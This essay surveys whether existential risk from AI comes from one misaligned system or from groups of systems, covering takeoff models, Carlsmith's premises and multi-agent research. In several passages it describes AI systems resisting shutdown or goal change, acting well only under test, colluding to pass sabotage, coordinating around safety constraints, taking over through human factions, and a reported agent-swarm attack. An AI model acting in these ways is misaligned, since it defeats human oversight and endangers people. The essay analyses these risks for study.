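# Whether existential risk from AI lies in single systems or in groups of them

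## What is the dispute about?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Researchers have discussed artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of such a risk for decades, and most of them have started from the case of one very capable AI system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend. A smaller group thinks the danger comes from interactions among many AI systems, or between AI systems and the firms and governments that use them, and that it may arise even when no single system has gone wrong.

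An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal over many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Several agents form a multi-agent system if they communicate or affect one another's results. For example, two trading programs at rival banks form a multi-agent system if each moves the prices the other acts on, even if neither has any information about the other.

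The single-system view holds that risk analysis should centre on what one misaligned AI system could do, while the collective view holds that it should centre on interactions among many AI systems, people and institutions. The single-system view has had far more attention. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell observed in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-scale risks, that most research papers on existential risk had dealt with the misalignment of a single advanced system. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues criticised the standard methods for making models safe for the same focus. Both papers are critical of the imbalance, but *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a general scheme for classifying such risks, also describes the common perspective as one that treats AI as a single independent tool or agent.

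### Three kinds of collective

"Collective" covers at least three different things, and an argument about one of them may fail for the others.

A software company might run two hundred copies of a coding model on one large program, with each copy writing its own piece. Copies coordinate well. Tomašev and colleagues point out that digital agents can communicate at very high bandwidth, and that a shared base model reduces misalignment inside the group. But copies also share faults, so a mistake that gets past one of them is likely to get past the rest. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for organisations that deploy groups of agents, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) include "model monoculture" as a risk factor.

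The members of a network of different agents have different skills and often different makers. *Distributional AGI Safety* gives the example of a financial report. One agent splits up the job. A second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth runs code to find trends in them, and the first then writes the summary. No member of the network could do financial analysis alone. If networks could combine skills in this way across enough kinds of work, the result would be what Tomašev and colleagues call patchwork AGI, general intelligence in a network whose members each lack it.

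The widest groups are societies of people, firms, states and AI systems. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between different companies' stock-trading algorithms took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. *TASRA* treats the crash as a harm for which nobody was primarily responsible. People later stepped in and reversed the damage, so the crash shows how such a harm can arise, but it is not a precedent for an irreversible disaster.

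A defender of the single-system view can fairly easily count the copies as one system running in many places. Networks are harder to count this way. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises the possibility that several simple systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals distinct from those of any member, in which case the group itself might be the single misaligned system. A society is the hardest to count as one system, since people still make many of its decisions.

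### Cause, prediction and remedy

The claim that a risk lies in a single system, or in a group, is ambiguous too. It may mean that the system or group causes the harm, that predicting the harm requires studying it, or that it is the place to intervene. In simple cases, all three are true of the same thing. For example, if a faulty valve is going to make a boiler explode, an inspector can foresee the explosion by examining the valve and prevent it by replacing the valve.

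With a bank run they come apart. A bank lends out most of what its depositors pay in, so it cannot repay them all on one afternoon even if its loans are perfectly sound. Suppose one customer spreads a false rumour that the bank is failing, and a queue forms. What set off the run was one person. But no study of that person, or of any other depositor taken alone, would have predicted it, because each depositor is content to leave the money where it is as long as the others do. What matters is how many withdrawals each expects from the rest, and that is a fact about the crowd. The usual remedy lies somewhere else again. A government that insures deposits removes the reason to queue, whoever starts the next rumour. (One could also call the bank's thin reserves the cause, and the rumour a mere trigger. Disputes about where a risk "really" lies are often disputes about that choice.)

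Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives a more everyday example. RAAPs are his term for social processes that reach the same result whichever particular agents carry them out. If a group is walking to a restaurant and someone wants to stop one member from going, it is sometimes easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk that one person out of it. Critch applies the same thought to human extinction. One can describe such a disaster as the combined work of many agents, none of them primarily responsible, or as the result of competitive pressure that gradually displaced people. He regards the two descriptions as compatible, like chemistry and biology as accounts of the human body. But the first suggests giving every agent strong preferences against human extinction, while the second suggests reducing the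 competitive pressure.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Much of the collective view grew out of a short policy essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). It started from the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, people use AI unethically, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt an election. In an accident, a system causes harm by behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories lead people to focus on the last step before the harm and on a single person or system whose better behaviour would have prevented it.

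Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how technology shapes the situation in which people make decisions, and how that situation shapes the technology in turn. Their historical example is the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped cause the war because their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but the example only has to show that such a cause is possible. A modern example would be AI that lets a state track an enemy's nuclear submarines. The enemy might then fear losing its ability to strike back and be tempted to strike first in a crisis. The resulting war need not involve any AI weapons.

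Their other main example is Uber's fatal self-driving car crash of early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off because they feared over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. A better vision system would not have saved the victim, but changing the engineers' incentives might have.

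The structural perspective assumes that, in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk roughly the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set off the snow. The assumption clearly doesn't hold everywhere, since the Uber engineers could have reduced the risk by leaving the brake on.

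*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 post, advises against classifying every risk as either misuse, accident or structure. Structure is a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural. The Uber crash, for example, had bad incentives behind it and arguably some incompetence as well.

### From 2014 to 2026

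Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is best known for its account of a single dominant AI, but it also covers multipolar scenarios, which Raemon and Dakara's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines as those in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay appeared in 2019, and the same year Eric Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many AI services with bounded tasks than from one monolithic agent. In May 2020 Critch and David Krueger published a long research agenda on human extinction, which Critch explained in the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. That September, Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2020) set the superintelligence perspective beside two broader ones. Critch's post on multipolar failure came out in March 2021 and *TASRA* in June 2023. After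 that the subject became more practical, because companies had begun to deploy agents in large numbers. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, published a taxonomy of multi-agent risks in February 2025, and *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Google DeepMind researchers, followed in December. In July 2026 OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents, a large group working with little central direction, had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

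### Weak and strong forms

The weak collective view is that groups of AI systems add risks that tests of single systems miss. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) puts it this way: "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents." Lewis Hammond and his co-authors hold this view in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, objecting that developers build and test systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a case that such tests would miss, in which agents coordinate to get round safety constraints that apply to each agent individually. *Institutional AI* (2026) goes a little further, claiming that a group of AI systems can fail because it is poorly organised, even after developers have aligned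 every model in it.

This claim is hard to deny but fairly modest. It doesn't imply that the added risks are existential, and Hammond and his co-authors concede that most of the dynamics they describe have not yet emerged. AI Impacts' 2024 page *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* grants that AI could worsen arms races and ruinous competition, but objects that no known case has been bad enough to threaten humanity and that AI might also ease such conflicts. The first objection applies equally to the single-system view, since no misaligned system has come close to ending humanity either.

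The strong collective view is that most existential risk from AI lies in groups of systems. Critch comes close to it in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a post of October 2024. He expects human extinction to result from "industrial dehumanization", in which industries automate one after another until they can sustain an economy without people. His personal estimate is a 44% chance that this process takes place between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying between 2040 and 2050. He leaves room for the other view, since he thinks loss of control over AI would be the most likely reason if all humans were dead as early as 2035.

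The weak single-system view is that one misaligned system could cause an existential catastrophe by itself, so single systems need study whatever risk groups may add. Most of the collective camp accepts this. Critch and Russell call the misalignment of individual systems a continuing problem, and in a 2020 essay Dafoe treats the superintelligence perspective as describing a sufficient but not necessary condition for existential risk. The two weak views are compatible.

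The strong single-system view is that most existential risk comes from one misaligned system, typically one that gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to take control of the world against all opposition. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues for something close to this view. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his reasoning from a podcast interview. In that reconstruction, he argues that permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, and that with an existential risk there is no second chance. On that reasoning, one failure is enough to cause an existential catastrophe, and the number of other systems matters little.

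Structure is a way of looking at risks rather than a separate category of them, so "most existential risk" needs a more careful reading. One workable approach is to ask how much of the danger would remain if every AI system reliably did what its operator wanted. People who hold the strong collective view expect most of it to remain, while those who hold the strong single-system view expect most of it to disappear. The test is rough because some of the remaining danger would come from malicious operators, which counts as misuse on either view.

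Having many systems isn't necessarily bad. Yann LeCun, another AI researcher whose reasoning Koçak and colleagues reconstructed, expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry so quickly that no single actor keeps a decisive lead, and he counts this as a reason to think catastrophic risks are manageable. Critch's stories of extinction also involve many competitors with similar technology, but he and LeCun disagree about what their competition would lead to. This fits the broader finding of *Why They Disagree* that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differ mainly over forecasts and what causes what, and seldom over present facts.

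Surveys of experts do not settle the dispute. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, and could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. They rated dangerous capabilities of AI systems and competitive dynamics among developers and states as equally severe, at 3.49 out of 5. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, if nobody took new precautions, at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition, with overlapping margins of error. Dangerous capabilities is a poor proxy for the single-system view, since the category includes misuse by people. The survey's threshold for a catastrophe was also far below extinction, at more than a million deaths (about one person in eight thousand) or 100 billion dollars in losses.

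## Why has one misaligned system been the usual threat model?

The usual argument is roughly that a very capable AI system could have almost any goal, and that more power would help it achieve most goals. If its developers accidentally give it a goal that conflicts with human interests, it may try to take power from people. The last step, and the only one that needs a single system, is that it will succeed if it is far enough ahead of everything that could oppose it.

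### Goals and power

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the first two steps their standard form. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a brilliant planner could have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if there are moral facts, because a system might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it needs to be moved to act on them.

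The orthogonality thesis only concerns which agents are possible. It gives no reason to expect that anyone will build an agent whose goal is to count grains of sand, and Bostrom adds that it doesn't imply it would be easy to give a system a chosen goal.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is closer to a prediction. Some intermediate goals are useful for many final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, the sand-counter can't count sand once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay in operation even if its designers placed no value on its survival. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its final goal, since a future version with a different goal would neglect the sand. He allows exceptions. An agent might do better to adopt keeping its promises as a final goal if other agents could inspect its goals and would otherwise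 refuse to deal with it.

Neither thesis depends on how many agents there are. If they hold for one system, they hold for every system in a group, and the exception about promises only makes sense if there are other agents.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute try to explain why a superintelligence would have dangerous goals, and not just why it could. Developers do not write goals into a modern AI system. They run an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they cannot yet tell from those numbers what its goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution, which favoured a taste for sweetness because sugar provided energy, but produced people who drink diet soda, which has almost none. They expect a superintelligence's goals to only loosely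 resemble what its training rewarded. They argue that few such goals would be best served by keeping people alive, and that people would lose the resulting conflict.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, illustrates this with a long story about one AI. But its reasoning applies to any developer's system, as the title suggests. If ten companies each built a superintelligence with present methods, then by the same reasoning, all ten would be misaligned.

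### Takeoff and the decisive lead

The number of systems starts to matter with takeoff, the transition from AI at roughly human level to AI far beyond it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom models its speed with two quantities. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Intelligence (I) then grows at a rate equal to optimisation power (O) divided by recalcitrance (R):

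dI/dt = O / R

At first, people supply nearly all of the optimisation power. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system begins to supply more than they do, and each improvement then adds to the effort behind the next. In one of his illustrations, a system doubles in capability every 18 months while people do the work. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system is a thousand times as capable within 17.9 months. This illustration assumes that recalcitrance falls in proportion as the system improves. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system does all the work, growth is only exponential, and if improvements get harder quickly enough, growth slows.

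The speed of takeoff affects how many projects go through it together. If it takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it side by side, and none will get far ahead. Bostrom also considers a case in between, where takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, and one project starts six months before its nearest rival. When the leader finishes, the rival is still three months short of its own crossover. Although the two takeoffs overlap by six months, Bostrom thinks the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage and could use it to disable the rival.

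Humans could also hold such an advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* discusses the thesis that AI could give one to an existing superpower. The AI might then be perfectly obedient, and the danger would come from the people giving it orders.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, rebuilt the argument with much less weight on takeoff. He put forward six claims about the period up to 2070, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it were true:

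1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, hacking or military strategy), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from power over people (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would, but still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
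4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and will collectively do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. Some of this power-seeking will add up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

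Carlsmith's premises do not require a single dominant system. The damage in premise 4 is collective, and premise 5 concerns power-seeking "in aggregate". Even one of his "systems" may consist of many smaller ones working together. He distinguishes fast takeoff from related ideas, such as takeoff that leaves one actor far ahead, and assumes none of them. He is concerned with people ending up without power, "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many". He compares our position to that of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single person or institution rules it.

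Parts of his argument are stronger when more organisations can build these systems, because it becomes more likely that at least one will be careless or cut corners to keep up with the others.

Carlsmith's argument does require individual systems to be misaligned. If every AI system reliably did what its operator wanted, premise 4 would be false and the argument would fail. His account of the cause therefore fits the single-system view, even though the catastrophe he describes might involve a very large number of systems. He was also much less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares that alignment is difficult, at least in 2021, when he gave premise 3 a probability of 40%.

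### Starting with one system

Researchers also have practical reasons to study systems one at a time. A developer can test a single model before releasing it, whereas the network of agents that the model will join may not exist yet. If the model behaves badly, it is usually clear which company built it and could be held responsible. It is also hard to make a group safe if nobody can trust its members. For example, when a company has one AI agent check code written by another, the check is worth little if the second agent would knowingly let the first one's sabotage through.

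These reasons have limits. Carlsmith points out that no developer can try all the inputs a system will meet after release. A system that gains influence from deployment also has a reason to behave well during tests, whatever its goals. As for untrustworthy members, human institutions manage them all the time. A bank that requires two employees to open the vault does not need either to be honest, only that they don't collude. (Two copies of one AI model might be more likely to collude than two bank employees.)

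Research can reasonably begin with a single misaligned system even if most of the danger lies elsewhere. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that a single "rogue AI" cannot represent misuse, organisational failure or competitive deployment, which have different causes and may need different safeguards. They also warn that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not automatically support the others. For example, a test in which a model resists shutdown provides evidence about instrumental convergence, but almost none about whether that model could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

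### From most capable to unopposed

The argument for a single dominant system is weakest on that last question. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) noted that an AI program might do more than the rest of humanity and still have no decisive strategic advantage. If its developer sold it widely, as usually happens with a new technology, copies would be working for thousands of rival customers. The copies would be one contender for power only if they acted together, which raises the question of when a group counts as one agent.

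Carlsmith stresses that whether a bid for power succeeds depends on the strength of the resistance as well as the system's own ability. By the time such a system is built, the world would probably have much better defences against AI than it had in 2021, some of them run by other AI systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports similar doubts among scholars of international relations. For example, James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle against the countermeasures a state could take to protect its nuclear deterrent, and others think spies would soon erase any lead.

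The United States tested an atomic bomb 49 months before the Soviet Union did, and did not take over the world. Participants in Grace's reading group disagreed about whether it could have. One thought a quick attack on Soviet cities might have worked. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

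The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires point the other way, since a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Members of the same group objected that disease and local rebels had helped the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, answered that an AI could have local help too. It might advise one human faction in a war between several and end up in charge. He seems right to me about how a takeover could happen, but it would then depend heavily on divisions among the people the AI defeated, so studying the AI alone would not predict it.

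### How a lead grows or shrinks

The value of a lead depends on the pace of progress. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one developer is four months behind another on the same path and starts at a capability of 1, where "capability" stands for whatever a lead consists of.

| | Capability doubles every 4 months | Capability doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's capability at the start | 2 | 1.26 |
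| Leader and laggard a year later | 16 and 8 | 2.52 and 2 |
| Leader's advantage if the laggard cuts its delay to one month | 19% | 6% |

With slow doubling, the leader is only 26% ahead. The laggard might catch up by buying more computers, hiring a few of the leader's staff or copying a published method. With fast doubling, the leader is twice as capable, and the laggard would need to do something more drastic, such as merging with an equally strong competitor or stealing the leader's model. Carlsmith argues more generally that rapid progress can turn a shorter lead in calendar time into a larger absolute advantage.

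Now suppose that AI takes over the research once a developer's capability reaches 2, and that the doubling time then falls from four months to two. The leader is already at 2. Over the next four months it doubles twice, to 8, while the laggard doubles once, to 2. The leader is now four times as capable as the laggard instead of twice. After that the laggard speeds up as well, and the ratio stays at four. The laggard has been four months behind throughout. If the doubling time kept falling, the ratio would keep rising even though the lag was still four months.

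A fourfold lead may not be decisive, though. A system that is four times as good at research does not have four times as many factories or soldiers, and three or four laggards might combine against it. They would have the best chance if they acted early, and so would a government that wanted to seize or shut down the leading project.

### How close are the rivals?

Bostrom examined strategically important technology races of the twentieth century and found that the gap between the two superpowers ranged from one month, for putting a person in space, to about five years, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Those projects needed rockets or nuclear material, but a method for training AI can spread in a paper or on a stolen drive. Running it at scale still takes many chips, though.

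The best-known recent case suggests that a lead in AI can be short. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match leading American ones at a fraction of the cost, despite US export controls on advanced chips. DeepSeek also published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so other developers could run and adapt the model.

R1 is good evidence that a follower can catch up with a published frontier model using less computing power than the leader. It is weaker evidence about the leader's unreleased systems, since a developer may keep its best system for its own research. Changes at the top of public rankings have the same limitation as evidence. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report on whether an early lead in AI could compound, adds that developers' capabilities may converge even if their countries' economic results do not.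 So R1 might show that the race tends towards balance, or only that one route to dominance was temporarily blocked.

All of this evidence also comes from a period when people still directed most AI research. It is useful for judging how fast ideas spread between human teams, but much less useful for predicting what would happen if one developer could replace its researchers with AI before the others could.

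### The critics, and the case for a widening lead

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, responded to an objection he kept hearing, that it was very unrealistic for a single AI, built by a single project, to race ahead of the rest. Critics expected rivals to be close behind the leader and coalitions to hold it in check. Kokotajlo disagreed, citing historical analogies, but described his reply as at best one argument among many.

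Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, quantified the objection in a guest contribution to Grace's post. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with an advantage still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely.

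A larger team needs a smaller jump, and the largest AI developers now spend far more than a billion dollars a year. With a budget of 100 billion dollars, the same arithmetic gives a required jump of about 100-fold. Another participant objected that a project needn't outproduce the whole economy if it can overpower the world's armies or steal what it needs. Christiano replied that a firm with that much economic power would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with theft. But he accepted that a sudden change in which resources matter could be dangerous. If AI research became most of what mattered, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might suddenly have 90% of the resources that mattered.

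Automated research is the most plausible way for that to happen. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive work done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as that done by humans. Once AI does about as much of this work as humans do, they expect research effort to surge and produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Rendall and his co-authors think the early stages may already be visible in the use of AI coding agents in AI engineering. Bostrom adds that a leader's discoveries might stop leaking, because a project run by AI would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe.

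The surge may be uneven across fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Weapons and factories will probably be among the slower fields, at least at first. Faster research also widens the gap between developers only if the leader keeps the benefit to itself, because a leader that sells access to its AI researchers to everyone speeds up its competitors too.

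A rough calculation shows how much progress would have to speed up for a short lead to become decisive. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of a decisive military lead, which he puts at about 20 to 30 years of technology. If a century of progress took ten years, a developer four months ahead would have a lead of a little over three years at the old pace, which is less than the American lead in atomic bombs. To turn four months into 20 years, progress would have to run at 60 times the old pace. Overcoming the whole world would also be much harder than winning the Gulf War, in which a broad coalition defeated one country.

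## Could general intelligence first appear in a network of agents?

Bostrom thought a superintelligence could be a group as well as a single mind. *Superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. He illustrates this with a planet that has our communications technology and a million times our population. If a scientist of Einstein's calibre appears once in every ten billion people, 700,000 of them would be alive there at once, though none would be cleverer than the best people on Earth. He thought collectives would do best on problems that split into parts members can solve and check separately.

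Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to software in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), calling it Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a system that delivers a particular result, such as a translated document, within limited time and resources. Services combine when one uses what another produces. For example, a service that designs machine parts might send each design to another that simulates the stresses on it. Drexler also counted developing new services as a service. If people want something that no existing service provides, development services can gather the data, then train and test a system to provide it.

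Together, the services could therefore cover any task, even though each one is narrow. Drexler concluded that people could get superhuman performance on any task they wanted without building a general agent that pursues long-term goals. AI research also consists of tasks, so services could speed up their own improvement without any one system rewriting itself. He accepted that people could build general agents, but saw no need for them.

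The argument's weak point is its assumption that useful work divides into bounded tasks. Running a company for a year does not divide easily, and a customer may prefer one agent that does the whole job. Since 2019 the leading developers have mostly built general models and sold them for almost every kind of work, although other companies often build narrower products on them.

### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a precedent but are most concerned with a general system that nobody sets out to build. They define AGI as AI that can do any task people routinely do. They argue that single models fall short because their skills are patchy. A model may reason at PhD level about a hard problem and then make a mistake on an easy one. If different agents have different gaps, a network of them could cover more tasks than any one of them could alone.

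In their example of a financial report, the agents have different tools, such as a search engine or a program for running code. Agents may also differ in their scaffolding, the software around a model that sets its working steps. Scaffolding that makes an agent good at reading company filings may make it worse at other work, so agents tend to specialise. To use one another's skills, they need a common way to communicate. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

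The economic argument is that the best general model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialized one might still cost slightly less. How quickly a network grows then depends on the cost of connecting agents to each other and to existing businesses. If that cost fell to nearly zero, the network could outgrow its safeguards.

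General intelligence might appear gradually as a network gains skills, or quite suddenly. A network might already contain every skill it needs while its agents keep sending work to the wrong partners. A better orchestrator, the agent that divides up a job and assigns the parts, could then make the network far more capable even if no other member improved. Tomašev and colleagues also allow for networks with no orchestrator and for networks that include people. They would still call a network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if AI agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks.

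Part of this case has dated quickly. *Distributional AGI Safety* cites time horizons below three hours for most models as evidence that single agents cannot complete long tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on mostly software-related tasks, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. Single models are therefore overcoming one of the limits that a network was supposed to overcome. But those models can join networks too, so it matters how much a group adds to a model that is already strong.

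### Groups and single agents on equal budgets

A hundred agents may beat one agent simply because they use a hundred times as much computing power. To find out what working together adds, researchers have to give the single agent as much computing power as the whole group.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) came close to this by giving single agents and teams the same maximum total number of steps. On financial analysis, one of their six benchmarks, single agents scored 0.349 on average and teams with an orchestrator scored 0.631, because several agents could look through news and filings at once. On a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, every type of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned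 one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent's task needed a separate agent.

So financial analysis suits a team, but it is a weaker example of a new capability because single agents could already do about a third of the tasks.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports no clear benefit from using a team of agents on simulated household tasks. With the same total number of calls to the model, a team with three roles solved about two more tasks out of 134 than a single agent, a difference well within chance. When the team had two to three times as much computing power, it tied with the single agent.

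The best evidence that a group can do something its members cannot comes from Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to finish one of the games in 64 attempts alone. Teams of five copies that shared their findings finished it in 65% of 20 attempts. Sixty-four failures are compatible with a solo success rate of up to about 4.6%, but even at that rate, five agents working separately would produce at least one success only about 21% of the time.

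The five team members had the same total number of moves as five separate agents, but used nearly twice as many output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes). Still, across all 25 games, it took 33 separate agents and 4.9 times as many tokens to match the success rate of a team of five. Giving a single agent five times the usual number of moves was no substitute either, as it never cleared any level of that game in more than 10% of its attempts.

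Another of their experiments suggests how identical agents can complement one another once their experience differs. The agents had to write a program that packs irregular tiles into as small a rectangle as possible. One agent proposed putting each tile where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its version was slow and barely raised the score. A second agent read the message and, without looking at the code, wrote a version fast enough to work well. A third then improved the rule by counting the walls of the rectangle as well. This team scored 0.945, the best result among 20 teams of three. Sixty agents working alone had the same total agent-hours as the 20 teams, and the best of them scored 0.883.

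The teams' advantage depended on having enough time and a clear score. Teams did worse than a single agent when they had to share one agent's allowance of moves. On a set of computer tasks where the available feedback didn't reliably show which attempt was better, two agents that communicated did no better than two that worked separately.

### Why the largest group may not be the best

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, compared three ways of organizing 100 agents, with 12 hours for each agent. Ten teams of ten did better than 100 separate agents on all but two of the 12 tasks. The researchers also tried a single team of 100 on four of the tasks, and it lost to the ten smaller teams every time. For each arrangement, a program scored every attempt and only the best one counted.

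The advantage of the middle option follows from a simple formula. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the expected best score is

μ + σ × a(N)

Here μ is the average score of one attempt, σ is the standard deviation and N is the number of separate attempts. The multiplier a(N) is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. On a machine-learning task, agents working alone averaged 52.1 (standard deviation 11.8), while teams of ten averaged 79.0 (standard deviation 8.5). The best of 100 separate agents should therefore score about 82, and the best of ten teams about 92.

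One team of 100 is a single attempt, so it gets nothing from the second term and needs a higher average to win. But the average fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Wang and colleagues think agents copy each other's best solution, which helps a small team but makes a large one settle on one too early. However, they ran each of the larger sizes only one to five times, and agents in the largest teams saw only part of the list of posts on their shared forum.

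These results count somewhat against the idea that general intelligence could emerge suddenly through an orchestrator. When one agent assigned the work and the others could not talk to each other, teams did worse than teams without an orchestrator on all three tasks tested, and worse than separate agents. The workers spent time waiting for the orchestrator. In Kim and colleagues' financial test, teams with an orchestrator did best, but teams without one were close behind at 0.609. A much better orchestrator might still produce a jump, but current ones can easily become the bottleneck.

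### From 45 agents to 10,000

The larger and better-known demonstrations did not hold total computing power equal. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents shared a forum and looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while separate agents found 21 with 6.5 million. The group therefore found about three times as many flaws per token. But Anthropic had told the separate agents to search only the core of each project, and about half of the group's finds were elsewhere. Within the core, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The model also mattered a lot, since the same kind of group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

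OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, which interviewed OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. The company gives a model tools for messaging the other agents and encourages them all to achieve objectives together. Brown called this very difficult. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

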